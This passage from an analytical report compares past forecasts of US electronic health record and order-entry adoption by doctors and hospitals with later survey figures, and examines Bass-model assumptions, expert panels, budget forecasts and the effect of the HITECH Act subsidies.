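Other forecasters relied on expert judgement. In a Delphi survey, experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then reconsider their own. *Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (Ahmad, Raghavan and Martz, 2011; first published in 2010) used this method with 40 chief information officers, the executives who run computer systems in health care organisations. A majority expected 40–49% of providers to be using EHRs by 2014.

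The executives bought EHR systems for a living, but their forecast was too low on every measure. If "providers" meant doctors, it was 34 to 43 points too low for any EHR, 25 to 34 points too low for a certified EHR, and 2 to 11 points too low for a basic EHR. If "providers" meant hospitals, 97% of which had a certified system in 2014, it was about 50 points too low.

They were better at predicting which doctors would be slow to adopt records. Their answers identified whether a doctor was affiliated with a hospital or worked independently as an important influence on success, which is consistent with the later surveys. In 2014, doctors in physician-owned practices had the lowest adoption on all three measures. In 2024, their adoption of any EHR was still only 92.8%, compared with 99.6% in practices owned by academic medical centres.

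A second panel forecast the total much more accurately. In November 2010, Blavin and Buntin brought 18 experts from industry, medicine, research and government to a two-day meeting near Washington. The experts filled in a questionnaire without discussing it, then filled it in again after seeing the spread of answers, taking part in a discussion and viewing scenarios from ONC's model. The main question was how many doctors would qualify for the federal payments, but the experts also forecast how many would have at least a basic EHR.

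For primary care doctors in practices of ten or fewer, the average forecast of adoption was 34% for 2012, 50% for 2014 and 76% for 2019. For those in larger practices it was 62%, 73% and 90%. For specialists it was 33% for 2012 and 58% for 2015, which implies about 50% for 2014. Weighting the groups by the number of doctors in each gives 36% for 2012 and 52% for 2014. The survey found 39.6% and 51%, so the forecasts were about 4 points too low for 2012 and 1 point too high for 2014.

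This panel had several advantages over the earlier forecasters. Congress had already passed the subsidies, the experts received baseline figures for the exact measure they were forecasting, and they were looking only four years ahead. Individual forecasts still varied widely around the average. For small primary care practices in 2014, forecasts of basic adoption ranged from 15% to 80%, so a health department that had consulted only one of these experts could easily have planned for a number that was wrong by 30 points. One panel is not enough evidence to tell whether averaging 18 opinions is a reliable method or worked well here by chance.

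The table compares the forecasts for 2014, using the estimates above for small practices and the survey figures for all office-based doctors.

| Forecast | Level forecast for 2014 | Error, any EHR | Error, certified EHR | Error, basic EHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, 2006, small practices | about 62% (reconstructed) | −15 | −8 | more than +11 |
| Ford and co-authors, 2009, small practices | 47% | −30 | −23 | close to zero |
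| Ahmad and colleagues, "providers" (as doctors) | 40–49% | −43 to −34 | −34 to −25 | −11 to −2 |
| Blavin and Buntin, all office-based doctors | 52% (weighted) | does not apply | does not apply | +1 |

Three of the four forecasts are close to half of doctors, as was David Blumenthal's in 2006. One possible reason is that these forecasters had in mind a record with real clinical functions, which about half of doctors did have by then. Blumenthal may have meant a more complete record, since the study he was presenting found, according to Reichard, that only about 9% of doctors used comprehensive systems. By 2012 only 23.5% had a fully functional system, so a forecast of half by 2014 would probably have been too high on that measure.

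### Skill or luck in the 2006 forecast

The accuracy of the 2006 forecast for 2024 is less impressive because 2024 was easier to predict than 2014 for anyone who believed that nearly all doctors would eventually adopt. S-curves with quite different slopes come together near the top. With 2003 as the starting year, the illustrative Bass curves with q at 0.2 and 0.3 are 15 points apart in 2014 but only three points apart in 2024, at 96% and 99%.

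The model also fit the years in between poorly. When p is zero, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a factor of e^q each year, so any two survey figures are enough to calculate q. If a single Bass curve had fit the data, q would have stayed about the same throughout.

| Period | Any EHR, all office-based doctors | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 18.2% to about 24% | 0.09 |
| 2005–2008 | about 24% to 42% | 0.28 |
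| 2008–2014 | 42% to 83% | 0.32 |
| 2014–2024 | 83% to 95% | 0.14 |
| 2001–2024 | 18.2% to 95% | 0.19 |

The implied q more than tripled and then fell by more than half. The survey added postal questionnaires in 2008, which may have affected the second row slightly, but q was already about 0.27 from 2005 to 2007. Its average over the whole period was 0.19, close to the 0.165 that reproduces the 2006 forecast, because the slow years at either end offset the fast ones in the middle. Ford and colleagues did not foresee the acceleration or the slowdown.

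The forecast also benefited from some luck in its input data. Ford and colleagues cited federal figures that put use below 18% from 2001 to 2003, so the one survey that had asked the same question repeatedly showed almost no growth in those years. A curve fitted only to that survey would have been nearly flat and forecast very low adoption for 2024. The growth in Ford and colleagues' three data points apparently came from comparing different surveys, and it happened to be close to the long-run rate.

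Ford and colleagues deserve some credit for their choice of method. They assumed that doctors would copy each other and that most would eventually adopt electronic records, and both assumptions did better than extending the recent trend. A straight line through the federal figures for 2001 and 2005 rises by 1.4 points a year and reaches only 51% in 2024. Even the conservative curve from Ford and colleagues reached 87%, contrary to the common objection that doctors were too attached to paper ever to change.

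The forecast's match with the 2024 figure may also depend partly on which doctors were left to survey. The Bass model assumes a fixed group of potential adopters, but ONC notes that fewer doctors work in solo and physician-led practices than ten years ago. If a town has 100 doctors in small practices, 80 of them with electronic records, and ten of the 20 without records retire, adoption rises from 80% to 89% although nobody has bought a new system. If many of the doctors who left small practices were still using paper, this effect raised the 2024 figure, and a forecast that ignored it was accurate partly by chance.

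Ford and colleagues also drew a policy lesson that their method could not support. Their optimistic curve had a markedly higher q than the other two and a slightly lower p, which they took as evidence that influence among doctors speeds adoption more than outside pressure does. They therefore recommended training in medical schools and one-to-one teaching in practices, and doubted that outside pressure alone would be enough. But they had made the optimistic curve by adding a standard deviation to the survey figures. A steeper curve must have a higher p or q, and which one rises depends on how the spreadsheet fits three numbers, not on how doctors behave. Adoption later grew fastest in the years when the government was paying for it, although it had been growing nearly as fast just before.

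They also warned that adoption might rise in a series of leaps as outside pressure grew, instead of following a smooth S-curve, because so much policy activity was under way. This proved right. They thought the surveys probably overstated use, for example because enthusiasts were more likely to reply, so even the conservative curve might be too high. That curve turned out to be too low, at least on the any-EHR and certified measures.

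Neither warning affected the numbers they published. Suppose a forecaster in 2006 had expected 60% adoption in small practices by 2014 under existing policy and 80% if Congress paid doctors to adopt, and had thought Congress was as likely to pay as not. The forecaster could have published the average, 70%, along with both figures, so that a health department or software company could see how much adoption depended on Congress. Readers could not see this from Ford and colleagues' conservative and optimistic curves, which gave about 56% and 72%.

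## Forecasts for hospital order entry and hospital records

Two years after his forecast for doctors, Eric Ford led a forecast of order entry in hospitals, using the same method. *Predicting computerized physician order entry system adoption in US hospitals* (Ford, McAlearney and colleagues, 2008) used data from the Leapfrog Group, which employers founded in 2000 to publish information on hospital safety. Leapfrog gave its top rating for order entry to hospitals where clinicians entered at least 75% of medication orders by computer. Ford and colleagues counted only these hospitals as adopters, so they treated a hospital with order entry on three of its ten wards the same as one that used only paper.

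The forecast had three scenarios based on Leapfrog's surveys for 2002 to 2004. The optimistic one used the 661 hospitals that had replied every year. The best estimate used 1,007 hospitals that Leapfrog had approached, or that had volunteered, in all three years. It counted hospitals that did not reply as non-adopters, on the assumption that any hospital with a working system would have reported it. The conservative scenario used every hospital Leapfrog approached each year, a list that kept growing, which flattens the adoption curve. If 4 of 100 hospitals have order entry in one year and 5 of 140 in the next, the number of adopters has risen but their share has fallen from 4% to 3.6%.

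The best estimate started at 2.89% and reached 80% of urban hospitals in 2029. The conservative scenario rose in a straight line to only 20% by 2038.

The best estimate, 2.89% of 1,007 hospitals, represented only 29 hospitals. The fitting procedure allowed an error of half a percentage point each year, as in the forecast for doctors, but an error of that size matters much more when adoption is so low. If adoption were 2.9% in 2002 and 4.1% in 2004, a curve half a point too low in 2002 and half a point too high in 2004 would reach 80% in 2017. With the errors reversed, it would reach 80% after 2150.

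### Order entry came early

A Bass curve with p at zero that passes through 2.89% in 2002 and 80% in 2029 has a q of about 0.18. Its forecasts for the years in between are approximate, and a small positive p would raise them by up to about six percentage points.

| Year | Forecast (reconstructed) | Hospitals meeting Leapfrog's standard | Hospitals with any order entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11% | 14% | 33% |
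| 2013 | 18% | 43% | 76% |
| 2015 | 24% | 64% | 96% |
| 2016 | 27% | 74% | 96% (pharmacy survey) |
| 2018 | 35% | 66% | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 90% | – |

The figures for Leapfrog's standard up to 2013 come from Leapfrog Group's *Results of the 2014 Leapfrog Hospital Survey*, and the 2015 figure comes from its *Preventing Medication Errors Report*. The 2016 figure comes from a later Leapfrog Group release, the 2018 figure from its *Fall 2024 Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade Shows Significant Progress in Patient Safety* (2024), and the 2024 figure from Danforth's *Leapfrog Hospital & ASC Surveys* (2025). For any order entry, Leapfrog Group reported 33% in 2010 and 96% in 2015, and the 2013 figure is the 1,090 hospitals that reported order entry in at least one unit divided by the 1,437 participating hospitals reported in Pharmacy Times' *CPOE System Use Grows in Hospitals* (2014).

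The other measure comes from a survey of pharmacy directors. Becker's Hospital Review reported that 2.7% of hospitals had order entry with decision support (software that checks orders for errors) in 2003, and 95.6% had it in 2016. ASHP, the pharmacists' association that runs the survey, based the 2016 figure on responses from 392 hospitals, about 30% of those it approached.

The baseline was sound, since the two measures started at 2.7% and 2.89%. In 2010 the forecast was still within a few points of Leapfrog's figure, but by 2016 it was 47 points too low on Leapfrog's standard and 68 points too low on the pharmacy measure. The timing errors differ more between the measures. The share of hospitals with any order entry passed 80% around 2014, about 15 years before the forecast date. The share meeting Leapfrog's standard passed 80% between 2018 and 2024, five to ten years before the forecast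 date.

Leapfrog's standard is also harder to meet than the one Ford and colleagues used. Besides entering 75% of medication orders by computer, a hospital must now pass a test showing that its system warns prescribers about at least half of common, serious errors. The forecast error on their original measure is therefore probably larger than the table suggests. Hospitals rarely go back to paper orders, so the drop between 2016 and 2018 may reflect a change in the standard or in the hospitals counted, since the 2018 figure covers hospitals that Leapfrog graded.

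The error nearly disappears if every hospital that did not reply to the Leapfrog survey counts as a non-adopter, as in the best estimate. In 2024, 66% of the hospitals Leapfrog approached returned the survey and 90% of those met the standard, so adoption would be 59%, three points below the curve. Counting non-replies this way was more reasonable in 2004, when order entry was rare and a hospital that had it would want to advertise it. Nearly every hospital now has a system, so a missing reply mostly means that the hospital did not want to fill in the form.

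The conservative scenario was too slow even by this strict measure. Among hospitals that replied, the share meeting the standard reached 20% in 2011, 27 years earlier than the scenario predicted. In 2014, about 790 hospitals met the standard, or 59% of the 1,339 with order entry. Leapfrog approached roughly 3,700 hospitals in 2024. If it approached a similar number in 2014, those 790 were about 21% of the total.

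### Why the forecast was too low

Ford and colleagues acknowledged that new financial incentives could make adoption depart from the S-curve and happen sooner, but they still thought it highly unlikely that order entry would be widespread in the near term. They expected payments to add only a few adopters, because hospital managers saw a poor return on the products of 2006, doctors found them awkward, and many installations failed. They thought hospitals were waiting for a better generation of software.

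Adoption of order entry rose rapidly once the HITECH payments began in 2011, and Leapfrog thought federal funding might largely explain the rise. Hospitals adopted the systems even though the software, while improved, was still far from good. In Leapfrog's tests, order entry systems gave no appropriate warning for 52% of potentially harmful orders in 2008–2010 and 36% in 2014, when they also missed 14% of potentially fatal orders. Poor products had slowed adoption when hospitals paid the full cost, but they were a much weaker obstacle once the government shared it.

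The Institute of Medicine made the opposite error, calling for faster adoption than hospitals achieved. In their abstract, Ford and colleagues wrote that the Institute had called for universal order entry by 1999, but in the body of the paper they described a call for electronic prescribing in all health care organisations by 2010. The 1999 date is probably a slip, since the Institute released its report on medical errors late that year. If it was a real deadline, almost every hospital missed it, since only 2% had any order entry in 2001. In 2010, 33% of hospitals had any order entry and 14% met Leapfrog's standard.

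The 2010 target was only about five years too early as a prediction of when nearly every hospital would have some order entry. The statistical forecast, which was for a lower level of 80%, was about 15 years too late. The target looks much less accurate by Leapfrog's standard, which 10% of responding hospitals still did not meet in 2024.

### The 9% baseline

Forecasts of hospital records had a different problem with their starting point. In 2009, Jha and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 9% of American hospitals had a "basic" electronic record in 2008. Congress passed the HITECH Act in 2009 too, and the 9% figure became the usual baseline for measuring the law's success. *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020) traced how people misread that figure. A White House press release in 2013 dropped the word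 "basic" and said that 9% of hospitals had adopted electronic records, so a reader could easily conclude that the other 91% used only paper.

A basic record required ten functions, including physicians' notes and medication order entry, all working in at least one unit of the hospital, so a hospital with nine counted as having no basic record. Everson and colleagues used the same survey and other sources from the time to produce several other measures of adoption in 2008. The last column of the table shows how long a Bass curve with p at zero and q at 0.3 takes to reach 80% from each starting point.

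| Description of hospitals in 2008 | Level | Years until 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All ten basic functions | 9% | 12.3 |
| All ten, allowing for wrong survey answers | 30% | 7.4 |
| At least stage 3 on the industry scale of 0 to 7 | 42% | 5.7 |
| Average share of the ten functions in place | 58% | 3.5 |
| Any electronic record, complete or partial | 73% | 1.3 |

A forecaster who started from 9% would have expected 80% adoption in 2020, and one who started from 73% would have expected it in 2009. Each forecast should be compared with an outcome counted the same way as its starting point. The share of hospitals with all ten functions was 76% in 2014 and 88% in 2016, so it passed 80% around 2015. The forecast from 9% would have been about five years too late, even though it assumed fairly fast adoption.

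Many of the hospitals without a basic record were close to having one. In 2008, 37% of hospitals had at least eight of a basic record's ten functions, and the two they most often lacked were physicians' notes and medication order entry. The Bass model treats all non-adopters alike, whether they need one more module or have only paper charts. A forecaster who knew how many functions each hospital had could have expected a fast rise from the 9% level without knowing about subsidies.

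Everson and colleagues gave an example of the effect of an all-or-nothing definition. Suppose each of ten functions is present in 90% of hospitals. If the missing functions are spread randomly across hospitals, only 35% of hospitals have all ten. If the same 10% of hospitals lack all ten, the other 90% have all of them.

Their 30% figure is less convincing than the others. They estimated how uncertain each hospital's score was and counted every hospital whose margin of error included a perfect score. This gives the number of hospitals that might have had all ten functions, not the number that probably did. Of the 885 hospitals they counted, 259 had reported lacking both medication order entry and physicians' notes. Some hospitals may also have wrongly claimed all ten functions. The 58% average and the 73% for any record don't have this problem, though the average measures progress within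 hospitals, not the share that adopted.

### The hospital series to 2024

ONC's online chart, *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), puts four measures side by side.

| Year | Fully electronic | Partly electronic | Basic EHR | Certified EHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7% | 69% | 9% | – |
| 2010 | 33% | 53% | 16% | – |
| 2012 | 51% | 42% | 44% | 91% |
| 2014 | – | – | 76% | 99% |
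| 2016 | – | – | 88% | 99% |
| 2018 | – | – | 98% | 99% |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 99% |

In 2008, 76% of hospitals kept fully or partly electronic records. About a quarter relied on paper alone, far fewer than the 91% the misreading implied.

The choice of measure mattered most in 2012, when the basic and certified figures were 47 points apart. By 2018 the gap was one point, so the choice hardly affects the score of a forecast for 2018 or later.

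Comparing early adoption of basic records with later adoption of certified ones mainly distorts the speed of the change. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports that adoption among hospitals has risen 87 percentage points since 2008, based on a chart that switches measures in 2014. That total is about right, since basic adoption alone rose 89 points between 2008 and 2018. But Everson and colleagues cite a 2019 news report that compared 9% in 2008 with 72% in 2011, although the 2011 figure was only 28% under the basic definition.

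Hospitals adopted records very fast, even when adoption is tracked by a single measure. Between 2010 and 2014, the share with a basic record grew at a rate equivalent to a q of about 0.7, with p set to zero. That is nearly four times the q in the 2008 order entry forecast and well above even the 0.51 for ultrasound imaging.

### Forecasting the top of an eight-stage scale

Once nearly every hospital used some kind of electronic record, forecasters turned to how much the records could do. Kharrazi, Ford and colleagues fitted a version of the Bass model to data from 2006 to 2014 on hospitals' progress through an eight-stage scale from HIMSS, a health information technology association. At stage 5, one step above order entry, digital images have replaced film. Stage 6 requires structured physicians' notes, advanced decision support and bar-code checks when nurses give drugs. At stage 7, the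 hospital no longer uses paper charts and can readily share records with others.

The model predicted that most hospitals would be at stage 5 or above by 2020. The number at stage 5 would peak in 2019 and the number at stage 6 in 2026, and most hospitals would still not have reached stage 7 by 2035. More than 800 would stall at stage 5 and more than 2,200 at stage 6. Together they would make up over 55% of the roughly 5,400 hospitals in the data.

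Without stage counts for the later years, the forecasts can be checked only indirectly, through surveys of individual functions. The prediction for 2020 was almost certainly right, but it was an easy one, since about 68% of hospitals were already at stage 4 or above in 2014. *Pre-pandemic assessment*, a study of hospital surveys, found electronic physicians' notes in fewer than 20% of hospitals in 2009 and in roughly 90% by 2019.

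Bar-code checks are the best clue to when hospitals reached stage 6. About 93% of hospitals had some bar-code system in 2016, according to ASHP, but only 47% of those Leapfrog graded met its standard for bar-code use in 2018. If Leapfrog's standard is close to what stage 6 requires, about half of hospitals could not have been past stage 5 in 2018, which fits a peak around 2019. The share meeting the standard rose to 88% in 2024 and, according to TechTarget's *Leapfrog*, to 93% in 2025. Hospitals may therefore have moved on from stage 5 somewhat faster than forecast. The 2025 figure probably overstates the share for all hospitals, though, because a federal court ruling had led Leapfrog to stop grading hospitals that did not take part in its surveys. These figures also don't show how many hospitals met the stage 6 requirement for decision support. The forecast dates for stages 5 and 6 look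 right to within a few years, but there is too little evidence to calculate the error in percentage points.

The stage 7 forecast is the most doubtful because the model had almost no data on that stage. Kharrazi and colleagues estimated a p of 0.026 and a q of 0.001 for stage 7, which gives each remaining hospital a nearly constant chance of under 3% a year of reaching it. At that rate, starting from zero in 2014, about 42% of hospitals would reach stage 7 by 2035. They declined to interpret the coefficients for stages 6 and 7 because so few hospitals had reached them, yet the 2035 forecast depends on those coefficients. For stage 4, which many hospitals had already reached, they estimated a q of 0.505. Even a q of 0.1 for stage 7 would raise the 2035 figure to 73%.

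As in the forecast for doctors, the coefficients revealed little about causes. Kharrazi and colleagues found a high p for stages 1 to 3 and concluded that federal payments had played a large part. But the number of hospitals at stage 2 peaked in 2007, two years before Congress passed the HITECH Act. In the fitted model, stage 4 spread mostly by imitation, although hospitals were installing order entry in the years when the government was making the payments. A Bass model fitted to a single country's history cannot distinguish hospitals copying each other from hospitals responding to the same payments.

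## Forecasts made for Congress of what subsidies would do

Ford and colleagues published their forecasts without knowing whether Congress would pay doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records. In January 2009, Congressional Budget Office staff had to forecast the effects of such payments because Congress was considering the HITECH Act and members wanted to know what it would cost. The President signed the act on 17 February 2009 as part of an economic stimulus law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*.

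### How the law worked

Congress offered doctors and hospitals yearly bonuses from Medicare or Medicaid starting in 2011, with penalties to follow later. To qualify, they needed a certified record system and had to pass tests of "meaningful use". A practice that had bought a system years earlier might have to upgrade or replace it.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) set the first tests in July 2010. Doctors had to meet 15 core objectives and choose five more from a list of ten. For example, they had to send more than 40% of eligible prescriptions electronically, keep a list of current medical problems for more than 80% of their patients, and enter at least one drug order by computer for more than 30% of patients taking medication. CMS officials explained in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (2010) that they had kept the early tests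 easy because strict ones would put people off. A harder second stage began in 2014.

Each year, Medicare paid doctors 75% of their Medicare charges, up to a cap. The cap fell from $18,000 in the first year to $2,000 in the fifth, so a doctor could receive at most $44,000 over the five years. Medicaid paid up to $63,750, generally to doctors with at least 30% Medicaid patients, who only had to buy, install or upgrade a system to get the first payment. CMS estimated that a system cost $54,000 per doctor to adopt and $10,000 a year to maintain.

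Hospitals received much larger sums. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) gives the formula. For most hospitals, it starts with $1.77 million plus $200 for each patient discharged in a year, and multiplies the total by roughly the share of inpatient days that Medicare covers. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a 40% Medicare share would get about $1.5 million in the first year, then 75%, 50% and 25% of that in the next three, or $3.8 million in all. CMS also calculated $3.8 million for the median hospital, and expected the average hospital to spend $5 million to qualify and $1 million a year afterwards.

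Penalties began in 2015. Doctors who did not pass the tests lost 1% of their Medicare fees that year, 2% in 2016 and 3% in 2017. For a doctor billing Medicare $100,000 a year, the penalty rose from $1,000 to $3,000, much less than the cost of maintaining a system. Hospitals that failed lost a quarter of their annual increase in Medicare rates in 2015, half in 2016 and three-quarters from 2017.

### The budget office's two forecasts for 2019

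The Congressional Budget Office (2009) sent its forecast to the House committee handling the bill on 21 January 2009 (the letter's first page misprints the year as 2008). The forecast is conditional, with one arm for each of the two decisions Congress could make.

| Share adopting qualifying health IT by 2019 | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | about 45% | about 70% |
| Doctors | about 65% | about 90% |

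The office put the net cost of bonuses and penalties at $30.0 billion for 2011 to 2019, with $17.7 billion from Medicare and $12.4 billion from Medicaid. It expected net spending to peak at $7.1 billion in 2013 and turn negative by 2018, when penalties would exceed the remaining bonuses. Its estimate for the law as passed rose to $32.7 billion, with the same adoption rates.

Two footnotes in the letter matter for scoring the forecast. A month earlier, the office had forecast that about 40% of doctors would adopt health IT by 2019, under a stricter standard for exchanging data. It raised this to 65% because the bill's standard was looser. The change of definition added 25 percentage points to the forecast for doctors, as much as the subsidies did. In the other footnote, the office predicted near-universal adoption within 25 years even without a law. So it expected the law to speed up adoption,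 but expected this effect to fade.

The forecast that assumed the law would pass can be checked, because Congress passed it. Use of any electronic health record among doctors was 83% in 2014 and 95% in 2024, so it was probably about 90% in 2019. The survey's figure of 72% for certified systems in 2019 is probably too low, and *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* implies about 78% for 2021. Everson and colleagues report how many of those eligible ever took part in the payment scheme.

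| Measure | Doctors | Error of the 90% forecast | Hospitals | Error of the 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any EHR, 2019 | about 90% | close to zero | at least 99% | −29 |
| Certified EHR, 2019 | 72% to 78% | +12 to +18 | about 99% | −29 |
| Took part in the scheme | 60% | +30 | 98% | −28 |

The forecast for hospitals was far too low on every measure. More than 70% of hospitals had a certified system by 2012, at least seven years earlier than forecast.

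The forecast for doctors exactly matched the share using any EHR, but probably by coincidence. Blavin and Buntin report that the office forecast 85% adoption in 2014 with the law and 40% without it. But 42% of office-based doctors already used some kind of EHR in 2008, and the office can hardly have expected that share to fall over six years without the law. It must have had a stricter kind of system in mind, so certified adoption is the fairer test. On that measure, the forecast was 11 points too high for 2014 and 12 to 18 points too high for 2019. ONC's figures show certified adoption at 91% in 2024, about five years later than forecast.

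The cost forecast was more accurate than the adoption forecasts it was based on. Everson and colleagues put actual payments at $38.0 billion, with $21.8 billion going to hospitals and $16.2 billion to doctors and other professionals. This is $5.3 billion, or 16%, more than the forecast for the law as passed, partly because the forecast subtracted penalties. Two errors probably offset each other, since more hospitals and fewer doctors claimed bonuses than expected.

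Congress mainly needed to know the cost, which depends only on how many providers qualify with the law in place, because a hospital that would have bought a system anyway gets the same payment as one that the bonus persuaded. The office also expected the law to cut federal spending on health benefits by about $12 billion by 2019, but that figure depends on the difference between adoption with the law and adoption without it, which nobody can observe.

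Blavin and Buntin's panel of experts made a better forecast of how many doctors would qualify. In November 2010 they expected about 67% of office-based doctors to be meaningful users by 2019, after weighting the three groups of doctors by size, and 78% to have at least a basic EHR. If taking part in the scheme is the nearest measure of meaningful use, the 67% forecast was about seven points too high, while the budget office's was 30 points too high. The true error was somewhat larger, because some doctors took only the first Medicaid payment and never passed the tests. The panel had seen the tests, which CMS had not yet written when the budget office made its forecast.

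### The Medicare agency's scenarios

CMS officials also had to estimate the cost of their 2010 rule, and they published a low and a high scenario. For hospitals, they modelled each buyer's decision, roughly the method that Bower had thought infeasible in 2005. They calculated each hospital's likely Medicare payment and estimated its costs from its size and existing software. Then they assumed adoption rates based on the share of costs the payment would cover. In the high scenario, half of the hospitals that could recover 75% to 100% of their costs would have a certified system in 2011, 65% in 2012 and all by 2015.

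The response rates were still guesses, but the high scenario was close by 2015. In it, hospitals with certified systems accounted for 92.6% of the bonus money potentially available that year. About 99% of hospitals had a certified system, so the scenario was roughly six points too low, although one figure counts money and the other counts hospitals. Its figure for 2012 was 53.5%. That year 91% of hospitals had a certified system but only 44% had a basic one, so the scenario was about 37 points too low by the first measure or 10 points too high by the second. The first comparison is too harsh because owning certified software was not enough to earn a bonus.

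For doctors, CMS used Bass-model forecasts directly. Staff began with the 4% of doctors who had a fully functional system in a 2008 survey, added some of those who were installing one, and projected the total along the curve from Ford's 2009 study. They used the part of that curve based on pre-2004 data because they thought policy uncertainty had caused the later slowdown.

If this method put the share at 10% in 2011, a curve using the coefficients that reproduce Ford and colleagues' 2006 forecast gives about 12% in 2012 and 34% in 2019. The federal survey found that 23.5% of doctors had a fully functional system in 2012, about twice the curve's figure. CMS noted that its tests did not require a fully functional system, so the low scenario was pessimistic from the start.

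The doctors' scenarios also left out the effect of the bonuses. Under the law at the time, Medicare was due to cut doctors' fees by 21.3% in June 2010. CMS staff judged that the bonuses would have little influence beside a cut of that size, and assumed that neither would change Medicare doctors' behaviour. The Mercatus Center's *Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* scored the draft rule at 25 out of 60. According to the review, it was unclear how the low scenario differed from having no programme at all, and CMS did not say how probable either scenario was. In the final rule, CMS forecast a wide range of hospital payments for 2012, from $1.0 billion to $2.4 billion.

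### What would have happened without the law

Only causal studies can test the other arm of the budget office's forecast. Three of them estimate what the law added, and they disagree.

Dranove and colleagues compared hospitals that stood to gain a lot from the bonuses with those that stood to gain little. They studied 854 hospitals that belonged to no chain, because a chain's head office may decide for all its members. They counted a hospital as an adopter once it had signed a contract for order entry or for software in which doctors write notes. They calculated each hospital's expected bonus from 2006 to 2008 records so that hospitals could not influence the measure by changing their mix of patients. Before the law, the link between a hospital's expected bonus and its chance of adopting was stable. In 2009 and 2010, hospitals with more to gain began to adopt faster.

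Adoption in this group rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Dranove and colleagues estimated that without the law it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013, so the law brought adoption forward by two years. Bonuses averaged $6.2 million and also went to hospitals that would have adopted without help, so the total spent on bonuses came to $48 million per additional adopter.

Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared the adoption of electronic health records at hospitals that could claim bonuses and at those that could not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Their data covered 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Adoption at eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards, while the yearly gain at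 ineligible hospitals went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The yearly gain therefore increased by 11.0 points in the first group and 3.2 in the second, and they attributed the difference, 7.9 points when calculated from unrounded figures, to the law. In the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein concluded that "incentives work".

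In *Impact of the HITECH Act on physicians' adoption of electronic health records* (2016), Mennemeyer and colleagues fitted Bass and similar curves to the federal survey of doctors. They tested whether adoption rose above the curve in 2009–2010, when doctors expected the payments, or in 2011–2013, when they received them. Use of any EHR was at most 7 percentage points higher than the curve predicted without subsidies. That estimate was not statistically significant, and it shrank or turned negative when they changed the model. They found no substantial effect on basic systems.

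| Study | Who | What counts as adoption | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dranove and colleagues | Independent hospitals | Contract for order entry or doctors' notes | +10 points by 2011 |
| Adler-Milstein and Jha | Eligible hospitals | Electronic record in place | +7.9 points a year, 2011–2015 |
| Mennemeyer and colleagues | Office-based doctors | Any EHR in use | At most +7 points by 2013 |

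The studies disagree partly because of timing and definitions. Dranove and colleagues stopped in 2011, the first year of payments, and counted contracts for either of two functions, which many hospitals already had. The gains that Adler-Milstein and Jha report match the growth of the much stricter basic measure, which the law had much more room to raise. That measure rose from 16% in 2010 to 83.8% in 2015.

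Dranove and colleagues detect only the part of the law's effect that grows with the size of the bonus. If the law also convinced every hospital that paper records were on their way out, or made vendors work harder for all their customers, that effect is counted in the 67%, and the estimate of 10 points is too low. Adler-Milstein and Jha's estimate is probably too high. They assume that without the law, eligible hospitals would have sped up only as much as ineligible ones. But many general hospitals were already close to having a basic electronic record in 2008, so a jump was likely anyway, while ineligible hospitals were barely adopting at all.

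Mennemeyer and colleagues had no comparison group, and only five of their 13 yearly figures came after the law. They attributed most adoption to imitation, but some of what they counted as imitation may have been a response to the payments. *Diffusion dynamics of electronic health records* (2019) compares hospitals in Germany and the United States, finds a much higher imitation coefficient in the United States, and attributes it to government support. So the 7-point estimate may be too low. Two years before the Mennemeyer study, *Influence of HITECH Subsidy Payments on the Rate of Adoption* (2014), by Ford, Mennemeyer and colleagues, found that the subsidies did encourage primary care doctors to adopt, though unevenly.

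Both hospital studies suggest that the budget office's forecast of 45% adoption without the law was too low. If eligible hospitals had gained 6.3 points a year from 2010 (the 14.2 observed minus the 7.9 due to the law), they would have passed 45% around 2015 and reached about 73% in 2019. By this estimate the law added about 25 points by 2019, as the office predicted, even though both of its adoption levels were nearly 30 points too low. Extending Dranove and colleagues' projection on its own curve gives about 94% in 2019 without the law, though on their looser definition, which would mean the law added only about five points. The German figures are the best evidence for the office's view, since adoption of basic records there stalled at about 50% from 2011. But German hospitals work under different payment rules, and one country's experience is weak evidence about another's.

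The office seems to have been even further off about the law's effect on doctors. It expected the law to raise adoption by 45 percentage points by 2014, but Mennemeyer and colleagues found an increase of at most 7 points by 2013. Since 78% of doctors used some kind of EHR in 2013, at least 71% would have done so without the law, more than the 65% the office forecast for 2019 without it. The 65% forecast may have been reasonable under a stricter definition of an EHR, but the law had no clear effect on the adoption of basic systems, which suggests that the office still overestimated what the subsidies would add.

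### Does the law excuse the earlier forecasts?

The Bass forecasts may have missed only because they assumed no subsidies and Congress then introduced them. This explanation works fairly well for hospitals. Ford and colleagues' best estimate for order entry in 2015 was 24%, but 64% of responding hospitals met Leapfrog's standard that year, a miss of 40 points. If the law added 7.9 points a year for five years, it would account for 39 of those points.

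If the law only brought adoption forward by two years, as Dranove and colleagues estimated, adoption in 2015 without the law would have been 43%, the level reached in 2013, and the forecast would still have been 19 points too low. Both calculations are rough because they apply an effect measured on one definition to another, but they suggest that the law explains between half and nearly all of the error. For hospitals with any order entry, the error was 72 points in 2015, and the law explains much less of it.

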